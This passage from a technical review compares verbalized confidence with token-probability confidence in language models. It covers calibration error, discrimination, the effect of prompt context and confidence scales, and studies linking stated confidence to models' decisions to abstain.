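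Averaged over the five wordings, the stated number had the lower ECE in biology, computer science, history and psychology, and the token score did in economics, engineering, law, mathematics and physics. Zong and colleagues call the differences small, and in most subjects they are. In biology, for example, the averages were .131 for the stated number and .143 for the token score. The gaps were larger in engineering (.479 and .323) and law (.463 and .275).

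The large lead of token confidence in law may be an artifact of how Zong and colleagues pooled the data. They also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. On this measure, the token score did worse than the stated number in law. With the first wording, the token score had an ECE of .255 and a Brier score of .553. With ten equal bins, an ECE that low limits the Brier score to about .5, so the two figures cannot come from the same set of scores.

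GPT-4o mini gave free-text answers to PopQA, a set of 14,267 short factual questions about people and things of varying popularity, and got 38% right. The expected calibration error (ECE) was about .39 for its stated confidence and .41 for the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Both signals were badly overconfident, and neither was meaningfully better calibrated.

### Why stated numbers cluster near the top

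In the study by Ni and colleagues, Llama-2-7B called 81% of its answers "certain" when only 30% were right. One likely reason is that the model imitates the text it learned from. People who write down an answer have usually decided that it is correct, so that text may contain many confident answers and few stated with low confidence, such as 35%.

Post-training can add to this. Zong and colleagues cite two studies in which training on human preferences amplified overconfident language. If people prefer replies that sound sure, the training rewards the model for sounding sure even when its answer is wrong. The MMLU-Pro prompt may also contribute, because it gave .8765 as an example of the number format and .9500 as the confidence in a solved example, and a model can copy these as typical values.

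Greedy decoding also hides variation in the probabilities a model assigns to the possible confidence numbers. Because the stated confidences cluster, many answers tie, which limits discrimination. Suppose a model always states either 95% or 80% confidence, and states 95% for 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Its AUROC is only .60, although the stated confidences carry some information.

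However, Tian and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose markedly less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on ordinary factual questions, so their stated confidence is not always high. Asking the models for several guesses also improved their calibration, much as considering alternatives makes people less overconfident.

### Confidence in parts of a translation

Competition between wordings is a particular problem in translation, where two synonyms may both be correct. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) tested whether stated confidence avoids this problem. They used translations by Aya23 and Llama3-70B from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian, in which human annotators had marked the errors. Each language had 534 test sentences.

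The researchers obtained the token probabilities from the original translation. Their other internal measure was entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many possible next tokens. In separate prompts, they asked the model to rate individual words or tokens with either a number from 0 to 1 or one of six phrases. As in the study by Kumar and colleagues, the prompts did not tell the model that it was rating its own work.

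| Confidence measure | Aya23, average ECE | Llama3-70B, average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | .15 | .10 |
| Normalized entropy | .06 | .05 |
| Number for each word | .26 | .24 |
| Phrase for each word | .12 | .09 |

Confidence expressed in phrases matched or slightly beat token probability, whereas confidence expressed in numbers did much worse. Both models stated only multiples of .1, and almost all of Aya23's numbers for words were multiples of .2, so asking for a number added little precision.

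For Llama3-70B, the numerical ratings had the best AUROC despite their poor ECE. Errors were rare in these translations, so a method could achieve a low ECE by scoring nearly every token close to 1, without identifying the errors. This may partly explain entropy's success. All the methods plotted for Llama3-70B underestimated how often tokens were correct, so the usual overconfidence of stated numbers on factual questions does not carry over to every task.

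### Token probabilities after a chain of reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering, which changes what the probability of the final answer means. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) studied this in five open models, including two trained for reasoning, on three sets of math word problems (GSM8K, the harder GSMHard, and SVAMP). They did not collect stated percentages. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes the same comparison in its abstract and should not count as separate evidence.

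Ma and colleagues computed one confidence score from the tokens of the final answer and another from all the tokens of the response, including the reasoning. For the reasoning model Qwen3-8B-Thinking, the final-answer score had an ECE of .042 on GSM8K, where 95.8% of the answers were right, and .190 on GSMHard, where 81.0% were right. Both ECEs equal the error rate, so the model must have given its final answers a probability of practically 1 whether they were right or wrong. Once the reasoning reaches a number, the final answer only repeats it, so the answer's token probability mostly measures how reliably the model copies.

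The score for the whole response had a lower ECE than the answer score for nearly every model and dataset. Average token probabilities tended to rise during responses that ended in a right answer and fall during those that ended in a wrong one. But the overall level of the score hardly changed with difficulty. For Llama-3.2-3B, the arithmetic mean over the response had an ECE of .124 on GSM8K and .636 on GSMHard, while accuracy fell from 77.5% to 25.8%. Assuming the score was too high throughout, it averaged about .90 on GSM8K and .89 on GSMHard. It looked better calibrated on the easier problems mainly because accuracy there was closer to .90.

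P(True) did not solve the problem either. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the other reasoning model, P(True) had an ECE of .634 on GSMHard, almost the same as the answer score's .637.

The network still carried some uncertainty that the answer probabilities did not show, so a probability near 1 at the final answer doesn't imply that the whole computation was certain. Ma and colleagues kept the written response fixed, switched off random parts of the network and measured how much the predictions for the answer tokens varied. A score based on this variation had an ECE of only .028 for Qwen3-8B-Thinking on GSMHard. They had to tune how much of the network to switch off for each model and dataset, so the figure is not directly comparable with the untuned scores.

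### Why the studies disagree

The belief that token probabilities are well calibrated came largely from pretrained models, while later studies took verbalized confidence from post-trained ones. When both signals come from one post-trained model, post-training may already have distorted the token probabilities. Pretrained models are difficult to use for this comparison because they often fail to give a number in the requested format.

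Multiple choice also suits token confidence better than free text does, because a letter has no alternative wordings to split the probability. Token confidence is still not always better than verbalized confidence in multiple choice, as GPT-4o mini's mixed results on MMLU-Pro show.

Token-probability confidence can be computed in several ways, and the choice can matter more than the difference between the two signals. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) includes two likelihood scores for the same model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. One averages the log probabilities of an answer's tokens and the other adds them up. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, the averaged score had an ECE of .383 and the summed score .576. A True/False check by the same model gave .320 or .339, depending on the prompt. Token confidence can therefore look slightly or much worse than self-assessment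 depending only on how the token probabilities are combined.

Measured calibration also depends on how accurate the model is on the chosen questions. A confidence score that stays near .90 looks well calibrated when the model gets 88% right and badly calibrated when it gets 26% right. Stated confidence often clusters near the top of the scale, so it also looks better calibrated on easy questions. When two studies use questions of different difficulty, their ECEs may differ mainly because accuracy differs.

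### Which models expose token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as those in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, can read its logits. With closed models, access depends on the developer's interface. The two GPT-3.5 models that Ni and colleagues tested returned token probabilities. Zong and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for their comparison because it returns them and GPT-5 mini does not.

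They also had no token scores for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but they reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, so the scores may have been missing because of OpenRouter rather than Google's own interface. When an interface does not provide token probabilities, researchers can only ask the model for a number or estimate an answer's probability from repeated samples, as Tian and colleagues did. The direct comparisons above cover open models and older or smaller OpenAI models, so they do not establish which signal would be better calibrated in the strongest closed models of 2026.

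### A useful number and its origin

The signal with better calibration can be worse at filtering out mistakes. Zong and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer PopQA questions and used each signal to keep the 45% of answers with the highest confidence. Token confidence had the lower ECE over all the answers, at .443 compared with .533 for stated confidence. But selecting by stated confidence kept 64% of the right answers and withheld 64% of the wrong ones, compared with 55% and 60% for token confidence. The two methods used different prompts, which may account for part of the difference.

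Poor calibration is also fairly easy to correct after the model has produced its scores. Ma and colleagues used isotonic regression, which uses labelled examples to learn a rule that converts each score into an observed accuracy without reversing the order of the scores. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, this reduced the ECE of the answer score from .622 to .064. In their tests, 50 examples were often enough for a large improvement. The rule did not always transfer, and one learned on GSMHard made the same model's scores on GSM8K less well calibrated. Whether or not the correction works, it does not change how the model produced the original score.

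This limits what we can infer about direct readout from the comparison. Ni and colleagues suggest that stated confidence did worse because a model has no access to the probability distribution of its answer when it states its confidence. That may be true, but stated confidence would also have done worse if the model had read out its probabilities and reported them on an inflated scale. Better calibration would not establish a readout either. GPT-4 could have lowered its stated confidence on TruthfulQA because it detected uncertainty about each answer, or because it recognized a type of question designed to trick people.

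## How measurement choices change the comparison

Calibration studies may disagree partly because they read token probabilities in different contexts. To test how much context matters, Kim and Kang changed only the text in front of each answer when they read its token score, keeping the answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed. Changing the text often reversed which looked better, the stated confidence or the token score.

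### One answer in three contexts

Kim and Kang tested five post-trained models on open questions from four datasets, which gave 20 settings (combinations of model and dataset) and about 19,600 answers. They used Tian and colleagues' one-reply prompt, then placed each guess after other texts and ran the model again. A model computes a probability for every token in its input, even tokens it would not have chosen, so they could get a token score for the guess in any context.

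Suppose a model guesses "Andorra" with a stated confidence of 95%, and the guess counts as right. The table uses made-up figures to show how the token score could vary. The score is the geometric mean of the three token probabilities, and those of "or" and "ra" stay at .90 and .96.

| Context | Text before the answer | Probability of "And" | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare context | The user's message contains the question and ends with "Answer:" | .02 | .26 |
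| Answer slot | The user's message contains only the question, and the model's reply starts with "Answer:" | .04 | .33 |
| Guess slot | The user's message is the full confidence prompt, and the model's reply starts with "Guess:" | .67 | .83 |

The bare context has no instruction to be brief, so the model may give most of the probability to openings such as "The principality is". The confidence prompt includes an instruction to give the shortest possible guess, which makes "And" a likely first token. The score can therefore triple even though the question and answer are the same.

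### How far the comparison moved

The averages over the 20 settings follow the same pattern.

| | Bare context | Answer slot | Guess slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token score | .149 | .185 | .732 |
| Token AUROC | .568 | .549 | .757 |
| Verbalized AUROC | .702 | .702 | .702 |

For each setting, Kim and Kang subtracted the ECE of token confidence from the ECE of verbalized confidence. This gap averaged .304 in absolute value in the bare context. Moving to the guess slot changed the gap by .287 on average, almost as much as the gap itself. The equivalent gap in AUROC averaged .145 and changed by .189. Under each measure, the better signal switched in 8 of the 20 settings with a statistically clear lead in both contexts. If unclear leads count too, the better signal by AUROC switched in 13.

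The average signed ECE gap, however, hardly moved, from +.124 to +.126, because increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. Token scores tended to be too low in the bare context and too high in the guess slot, and which error is worse depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a model gets 70% right on one dataset and 20% on another, and every token score equals the average for its context, .15 in the bare context and .73 in the guess slot. On the easier dataset, the bare context is off by .55 and the guess slot by .03. On the harder one, the errors are .05 and .53. Each context does much better on one dataset, but their average errors are nearly the same, at .30 and .28, so a study that reported only the average would miss the effect.

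The change in AUROC is more serious than the change in ECE, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, and stretching the scores can change ECE without changing that ranking. Token AUROC rose in all 20 settings, so the context must have reordered the answers. For example, the correct answer "Andorra" might score .26 in the bare context while a wrong answer to another question scores .40, but in the guess slot "Andorra" might score .83 and the wrong answer .60.

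Kim and Kang also removed differences of scale by fitting a correction within each context, using the isotonic regression that Ma and colleagues applied to math problems. The Brier score, for which lower is better, was still .196 in the bare context and .170 in the guess slot. The corrections did not carry over between contexts. Applying the one learned in the guess slot to bare-context scores worsened the Brier score by .124 on average.

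The guess slot may have an unfair advantage because the model wrote its answers there, and with greedy decoding an answer tends to score highest in the context that produced it. To test this, Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with a prompt that asked for a short guess and no probability. These answers also had a higher AUROC in the guess slot (.730) than in the bare context (.573), although it was highest in the prompt that had produced them (.775). The ECE gap moved by .181 and the AUROC gap by .161. The advantage seems to account for some of the original effect, but a large part remains.

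### Which part of the prompt matters

The guess slot differs from the answer slot in several ways. To separate these differences, Kim and Kang scored the same answers after four versions of the user's message, each with two ways of starting the reply. Each cell below gives the token AUROC, followed by the mean token score.

| User's message | Reply starts with "Answer:" | Reply starts with "Guess:" |
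|---|---|---|
| Question alone | .549 / .185 | .611 / .229 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | .722 / .562 | .719 / .582 |
| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | .742 / .608 | .759 / .663 |
| Full confidence prompt | .709 / .612 | .757 / .732 |

The instruction to give only a short guess made the largest difference. It raised AUROC by .173 when the reply started with "Answer:" and by .109 when it started with "Guess:", and the effect was positive for every model. Requesting a probability lowered AUROC for replies starting with "Answer:" and left it almost unchanged for those starting with "Guess:" (.759 to .757). It raised the token score for the "Guess:" replies, so it affected calibration more than ranking.

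This is evidence against one explanation of the main result, that asking for confidence improves the model's token probabilities by prompting it to assess itself. More likely, the instruction removes uncertainty about how to phrase the reply, which had obscured uncertainty about the answer. The size of each step in the table depends on the order of the changes, so the steps are not fixed shares of the effect.

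The effect was also weaker when the models chose a lettered option on SciQ and MMLU, where phrasing mattered less. The ECE gap moved by only .071 on average, and by .027 without Qwen3.5-9B, the one model with large changes. The AUROC comparison never reversed. In this test, even the bare prompt told the model to give only a letter.

In base models, the context changed the ECE gap by .140 and the AUROC gap by .137, and token AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings. Post-training may make token probabilities more responsive to instructions, but this comparison is weak evidence for that because so many base-model replies broke the requested format.

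### Marking answers and combining tokens

Kim and Kang's main rule counts an answer as right if it matches a reference answer or if one contains the other, ignoring differences such as capitalization. "Principality of Andorra" would count as right when the reference is "Andorra". Under a stricter rule requiring an exact match, average accuracy fell from .493 to .387. (This excludes TruthfulQA, where models almost never match a reference exactly.) The stricter rule moved the ECE gap by .181 in favor of token confidence in the bare context, but by only .005 in the guess slot.

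The direction of the errors probably explains the difference. Stated confidence was usually too high, so lower accuracy made its ECE worse. Bare-context token scores were usually too low, so lower accuracy brought them closer to the actual accuracy. In the guess slot, both signals were too high, and both got worse by about the same amount. How answers are marked can therefore favor one signal even when neither signal changes.

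The context affected the comparison more than the choice between first-token probability and the geometric mean. Across the three contexts, the highest and lowest ECE gaps in a setting differed by .292 on average, and including first-token scores raised this to .336. In 17 of the 20 settings, which signal had the higher AUROC depended on which of the six combinations of context and token score was used. How Kim and Kang calculated ECE hardly mattered. The context reversed the comparison in 8 settings whether they used 5 bins or 50.

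A more basic mistake is to score the reference answer instead of the model's own. In the guess slot, this lowered the mean token score from .732 to .273 but raised token AUROC from .757 to .783. The higher AUROC is misleading because computing the score requires the answer key, so it doesn't measure the model's confidence in what it wrote. The reference tends to score high when the model is right, since it is often the same as the model's answer or close to it, and low when the model is wrong.

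### The scale for stated confidence

The stated number also depends on how researchers ask for it. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Rescaling confidence*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence in their answers on different scales. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, three values made up more than 78% of the ratings. The clustering remained under random sampling, with 88% of GPT-5.2's ratings on MMLU being multiples of five.

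Dai and Wang found that a 0–20 scale worked somewhat better than a 0–100 scale. They measured metacognitive efficiency, which is how well confidence separates right from wrong answers relative to how well the model does the task. Averaged over the six main models and a seventh, smaller one, it was .82 on the 0–20 scale and .76 on the 0–100 scale. ECE also fell by .02 to .04 in each of the six main models, while accuracy stayed within one percentage point. A 0–5 scale scored only .70, so fewer options were not always better. In a small test in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which studies models that grade other models' output, 0–100 worked better than 0–1.

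Dai and Wang also raised the bottom of the scale, telling models that 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty. Efficiency fell from .92 to .69 for GPT-5.2 and from .62 to .43 for Qwen3-30B. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings covered about 12 points on the ordinary scale but only about 3 on the new one. A model that read an internal quantity and converted it to any requested scale should have spread its ratings across the new range. The clustering suggests that habits about particular numbers affect the last step of turning an assessment into a number. The ratings still separated right answers from wrong ones, so the clustering doesn't rule out an underlying assessment.

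When stated confidence clusters on a few values, the scoring method can change which signal scores higher. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values on a set of movie-review sentences and gave exactly 95% more than half the time. They compared methods by discarding the least confident answers step by step and measuring the area under the resulting accuracy curve. Over four datasets, stated confidence scored .758 and token confidence .723 when they joined the points of the curve with straight lines. When they used steps instead, stated confidence scored .713 and token confidence still scored .723.

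Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend drawing the curve with steps rather than straight lines because a user cannot set a cutoff at an intermediate value that the model never outputs. A user could still discard some of the tied answers at random, which is closer to how Kim and Kang treat ties in a similar measure. But straight lines inflate the end of the curve. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when no answers remain, so a straight line from the most confident group to that endpoint rises as if the method could rank the answers within that group.

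The choice of scale does not explain Kim and Kang's main result. When they repeated the experiment with whole numbers from 0 to 100, the context still changed the ECE gap by .274 and the AUROC gap by .210.

### Which token confidence a report should match

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the probability of an answer as the only confidence signal that exists by construction, whereas researchers have to elicit or interpret the others. This is true of any single run, but the probability depends on the prompt. A stated number therefore has no single token confidence to match, so researchers testing for direct readout have to specify which score they use and explain why the model could be reporting it.

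If the hypothesis is that the model reads out the probabilities with which it wrote its answer, the score should come from the run that produced the answer. For Kim and Kang's one-reply prompt, that is the score in the guess slot. The bare-context score comes from a different run, which left nothing in the stored keys and values for the model to retrieve. If a model answers first and is asked for its confidence in a later message, the score should be computed from the prompt that led to the answer, without the later request. Measuring uncertainty about the fact itself is harder, because the score should then not depend on phrasing. Checking several contexts and adding up the probabilities of equivalent answers would both help.

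The wrong measurement choice can make one hypothesis look better supported than it is. In the bare context, stated confidence ranked answers much better than token confidence, which could suggest that the model judges its answers using information that isn't in its token probabilities. In the guess slot, token confidence ranked them better, and a rounded, noisy readout of it could plausibly do as well as stated confidence did. The averages are therefore no longer a reason to assume a separate evaluation, though they do not rule one out.

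### A procedure for a fair comparison

Kim and Kang reviewed 15 methods from 12 studies that compared stated confidence with a probability-based score. Nine methods took the score from a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and six took it from one that did. For example, Kumar and colleagues' prompt did not ask for confidence, while Ni and colleagues' prompt also asked whether the answer was certain. This difference may explain some of the conflicting results, although one person classified all the methods and had to infer the prompt context for four of them from the method.

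Kim and Kang's checklist asks researchers to report whether the model rates its own answer or a supplied one, which answer the token score belongs to, how it combines the tokens and what text comes before them. Together with the other results, it suggests the following procedure:

1. Use the same answer for the stated number, the token score and the correctness label.
2. Choose the scoring context from the question under study, before seeing the results, and publish its exact text, including any words that start the model's reply.
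3. State how the token probabilities become one score, and repeat the comparison with at least one alternative.
4. Report the confidence prompt and scale, how many different values the model used, and how the analysis treats ties.
5. Publish the rule for marking answers and check whether a stricter or looser one changes the result.
6. Report ECE and AUROC for each model and dataset in at least two contexts, with intervals. If the better signal changes, limit the conclusion to the context that fits the question.

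The evidence for this procedure comes mainly from open models with seven to nine billion parameters. The context effect was at least as large in checks on four bigger models, up to Qwen2.5-72B, though that model answered only 250 questions from each of three datasets. All the models used greedy decoding and gave short answers without reasoning first. In a long reply, or after a chain of reasoning, the model's own text comes between the prompt and the answer, which could make the prompt's effect smaller or larger.

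## Whether the two signals agree question by question

Two confidence signals can have the same calibration and discrimination and still disagree about which answers are doubtful. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and each signal takes only the values .9 and .5.

| Token confidence | Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | .9 | 25 | 25 |
| .9 | .5 | 25 | 20 |
| .5 | .9 | 25 | 20 |
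| .5 | .5 | 25 | 5 |

Stated confidence and token confidence are each .9 for 50 answers, 45 of them right, and .5 for the other 50, 25 of them right. Both therefore have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of .74. But stated confidence can't be a readout of token confidence, because only half the answers with a token confidence of .9 also have a stated confidence of .9.

A correlation across questions shows whether the two signals agree. Most studies use Spearman's coefficient, which compares how the two signals rank the questions. For n questions, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a question's two ranks. If token confidence ranks four questions 1, 2, 3, 4 and stated confidence ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, every difference is 1 and the coefficient is 1 − 24/60 = .6. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0. Because only the order matters, a model that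 read out its token probabilities but inflated them without changing their order would still score 1.

A high coefficient would not prove readout, however, because both signals may depend on how hard the question is. If each signal correlates at .65 with difficulty and nothing else connects them, they will correlate with each other at about .65 × .65 = .42. That is as high as the average Kumar and colleagues reported for GPT-4, the best model in their study.

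### Early correlations

Kumar and colleagues compared the normalized probability of the answer letter the model chose with the confidence phrase it picked in a second prompt. They used five multiple-choice datasets, which cover common sense (CommonsenseQA), riddles (RiddleSense) and science (QASC, OpenBookQA and ARC).

| Model | CommonsenseQA | QASC | RiddleSense | OpenBookQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
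| GPT-4 | .42 | .47 | .42 | .41 | .35 |
| GPT-3 with instruction training and human feedback | .40 | .40 | .35 | .25 | .25 |
| GPT-3 with instruction training | .15 | .16 | .19 | .13 | .17 |
| GPT-3 | .01 | −.01 | −.01 | −.02 | −.04 |
| Zephyr-7B | −.14 | −.10 | .02 | .12 | .15 |
| Phi-2 | −.02 | −.05 | .00 | .03 | .07 |

The paper marks every value as statistically significant, which can't be right for a coefficient of .00 on datasets of this size. Still, the correlation clearly increases across the three versions of GPT-3, which Kumar and colleagues suggest may be due to training on human feedback. That training could have given the model better access to its own uncertainty, or just taught it to use the phrases sensibly. The small models often failed at the task. Phi-2 sometimes listed several phrases instead of choosing one, and Zephyr repeated the answer options, so their low correlations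 are weak evidence about readout.

The correlation also depended on the confidence prompt. Kumar and colleagues tried five versions on GPT-3 with human feedback, and the correlation on CommonsenseQA ranged from .26 to .40. Their full prompt, which included phrases, answer options and a third-person description of the model, gave the highest correlation on CommonsenseQA and QASC but the lowest on OpenBookQA. Its average over the five datasets was .31, the same as for a plain numerical scale.

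Ni and colleagues had models add "certain" or "uncertain" to each short answer and found weaker agreement on individual questions. For the general questions in Natural Questions, the coefficient was .24 for Llama-2-7B, .37 for Mistral-7B, .23 for GPT-3.5 Instruct and .22 for ChatGPT. For questions about celebrities' families, the coefficient for GPT-3.5 Instruct was .38 when the question asked for a child and .13 when it asked for a parent.

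A choice of two words limits how high the coefficient can go. It is highest when the answers a model calls "certain" are exactly those with the highest token scores. If these make up a share p of its answers, the maximum is √(3p(1 − p)). This is .68 for Llama-2-7B, which called 81% of its answers certain, and .83 for GPT-3.5 Instruct, which called 64% of its answers about parents certain. The actual coefficients, .24 and .13, are much lower, so the coarse scale explains only part of the disagreement.

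Ni and colleagues then sorted the questions by token confidence, divided them into ten equal groups and correlated the group averages. For ChatGPT on Natural Questions, the coefficient rose from .22 to .95. Group averages can correlate this strongly even when the two signals agree very weakly on single questions. If the share of "certain" answers rose steadily from 70% in the lowest group to 88% in the highest, the averages would correlate perfectly, but token confidence would hardly help predict whether the model called a given answer "certain".

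Even the group averages did not always agree. For GPT-3.5 Instruct, they showed a clear trend on questions about children (.92) but almost no relationship on questions about parents. If the model simply read out its token probabilities, the trend should appear on both. This difference is evidence against a simple readout, unless something else affected the token scores for parents' names, such as a name having several acceptable forms.

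A model can also express confidence through its wording, as in "it's probably Andorra". In *MetaFaith* (2025), Gabrielle Liu and colleagues compared how decisively models worded their answers with how consistently they gave the same answer across repeated samples. The match was generally poor, although prompts based on ideas from human metacognition improved it.

### Two stated confidences from one model

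Low agreement between stated confidence and token confidence may partly reflect noise in the stated confidence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked four models to rate the same answers twice, once with one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and once with a number from 0 to 100. The models answered without reasoning first. The questions came from a four-option version of SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and from the science and engineering part of MMLU-Pro, which has ten options. The table gives the Spearman correlation for each pair of signals.

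| Questions and model | Phrase and number | Phrase and token score | Number and token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 27B | .38 | .32 | .33 |
| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 31B | .51 | .18 | .10 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | .51 | .33 | .51 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 235B | .36 | .24 | .51 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B | .03 | .17 | −.11 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 31B | .09 | .35 | .10 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | .39 | .39 | .39 |
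| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 235B | .46 | .32 | .43 |

GPT-4o's numbers agreed with its token confidence as well as they agreed with its own phrases. If a model ranks its answers differently depending on the rating format, no internal signal can match both rankings closely. A correlation of .4 with token confidence is therefore less damaging to the readout hypothesis than it first appears. Gemma 4 on SimpleQA is the best evidence for a separate source, because its phrases and numbers shared something that its token confidence mostly lacked. (On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 gave the number 100 nearly every time, so its numbers there are useless for ranking.)

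### Rating an answer and standing by it

Kumaran's main question was whether stated confidence tracks correctness at all, or whether it tracks the model's readiness to stand by its answer. The experiment had three steps, each in a separate call to the model:

1. The model chose an option, and Kumaran computed token confidence from the probabilities of the options, after a temperature adjustment fitted on other questions.
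2. The model saw the question and its previous answer and rated how likely the answer was to be correct. The prompt did not mention abstaining.
3. The model saw the question and answer again and decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The prompt warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

Token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than verbalized confidence did, with an AUROC of .62 to .80, compared with .53 to .65 for phrases and .51 to .68 for numbers. Kumaran then used each signal to predict whether the model would abstain in the third step. The decision-truth gap is the AUROC for predicting abstention minus the AUROC for predicting correctness. For Gemma 3 on SimpleQA, phrases had an AUROC of .79 for abstention and .56 for correctness, a gap of +.23.

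| Questions and model | Gap for phrases | Gap for numbers | Gap for token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 | +.23 | +.23 | +.14 |
| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 | +.26 | +.10 | −.04 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | +.12 | +.24 | +.10 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 | +.10 | +.25 | −.06 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 | +.12 | −.05 | +.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 | +.18 | −.01 | +.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | +.14 | +.20 | +.02 |
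| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 | +.05 | +.14 | −.05 |

The gap was larger for phrases than for token confidence in all eight cases. This was also true with a neutral prompt that left out the warning, even though GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%.

Stated confidence and token confidence were similarly useful for predicting abstention, despite the larger gap for stated confidence. The median AUROC for abstention was about .74 for stated confidence and .72 for token confidence. For correctness, the medians were about .60 and .72. Most of the difference between the gaps is therefore due to stated confidence being poor at identifying right answers.

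### A threshold on a noisy estimate

Kumaran considers a rival explanation for the gap, in which stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness and the model commits to an answer whenever the estimate is above some threshold. Suppose a model states 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% confidence for 100 answers each, of which 40, 50, 60 and 70 are right, respectively. It commits to every answer rated 60% or higher. Stated confidence then predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only .63. The gap is +.37, even though stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness.

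To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could account for. For each model and dataset, Kumaran fitted a straight line to predict stated confidence from token confidence. The residual is the actual stated confidence minus the predicted value. If a token confidence of .60 predicts a stated confidence of 75% and the model states 85%, the residual is +10 points. Token confidence stands in for the model's evidence about the answer because it was the best available predictor of correctness. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is only a noisy version of this evidence, the residual should predict neither correctness nor the decision. If stated confidence also contains a readiness to commit, the residual should predict the decision but not correctness.

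The results fit the second prediction. For phrases, the residual predicted abstention (median AUROC .64) but predicted correctness only at about chance (median .49). When Kumaran instead removed from token confidence the part that the phrases could account for, the residual still predicted both correctness (.69) and abstention (.63).

Question difficulty does not explain the result. On SimpleQA, Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence related to correctness and to a difficulty score, the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right. Controlling for difficulty barely changed how well the phrases predicted abstention. But the effect of all the controls together varied widely between models. The phrases kept 90% of their advantage over chance in predicting Gemma 4's decisions but only 17% in predicting GPT-4o's.

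The test is less decisive than Kumaran suggests because its result depends on where the noise in the ratings comes from. Noise that arises only as the model writes its rating would not affect the later decision. But a model may misjudge an answer in the same way when it rates it and when it decides whether to commit to it. Suppose two answers have a token confidence of .60 and are equally likely to be right. The model rates one at 80% because it contains a familiar name and the other at 40%, then commits to the first and abstains on the second. The residuals predict its decisions but not correctness, as Kumaran found, even though both ratings are the model's estimates of correctness.

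This problem is inherent in Kumaran's formal versions of the two explanations. In both, stated confidence is a signal about the truth plus a second term, which is noise in one version and a decision component unrelated to correctness in the other. The model abstains when the total falls below a threshold. Noise in that total will predict abstention exactly as a decision component would, so the residual test cannot distinguish the two explanations. It does show that the rating and the decision share something that is missing from token confidence and does not help identify right answers. A shared misjudgment is plausible because the two prompts present almost the same text and ask the model to assess the same answer.

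### Reasoning models

The gap also appeared in four models that reasoned before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning turned on. Kumaran tested them on SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA (a hard set of graduate-level questions) and the open-ended questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 94%. The gap for phrases was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a median of +.16. The exception was Kimi K2 Think on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gap was −.08.

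The comparison with token confidence is much weaker in models that reason before answering, because the final answer often just repeats what the reasoning has already settled. For SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, Kumaran cut off the written reasoning at 95% of its length, asked for an immediate answer and read the probabilities of the options. Only seven combinations had usable token scores. In four of them, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token confidence did, the reverse of the pattern in models that answered directly. Because token confidence is such a poor measure of the evidence here, removing the part of stated confidence that it explains can't do much to isolate a readiness to commit.

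The models also had their earlier written reasoning in context when they rated the answer and when they decided whether to commit. A remark in that reasoning, such as "I can't verify this", could therefore both lower the rating and make the model abstain.

### Looking for the decision inside the network

Kumaran next used a linear probe to predict Gemma 4's decision to commit or abstain from its activations just after its answer, before any request to make that decision. The probe reached an AUROC of .94, compared with about .82 for the two stated ratings and token confidence combined, so the activations contained more information about the decision than these signals did. A probe for correctness at the same position reached .66. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the probes reached only .68 for the decision and .53 for correctness. In Gemma 3, the probes after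 the answer reached .95 for the decision and .64 for correctness.

These results are good evidence that the model has an assessment relevant to its decision before it has to decide. They are weaker evidence that the assessment concerns commitment rather than correctness. The model computes its decision from its activations, whereas correctness depends on facts it may not have learned. A probe should therefore predict the decision more accurately than correctness, even if the model decides purely by estimating whether its answer is right.

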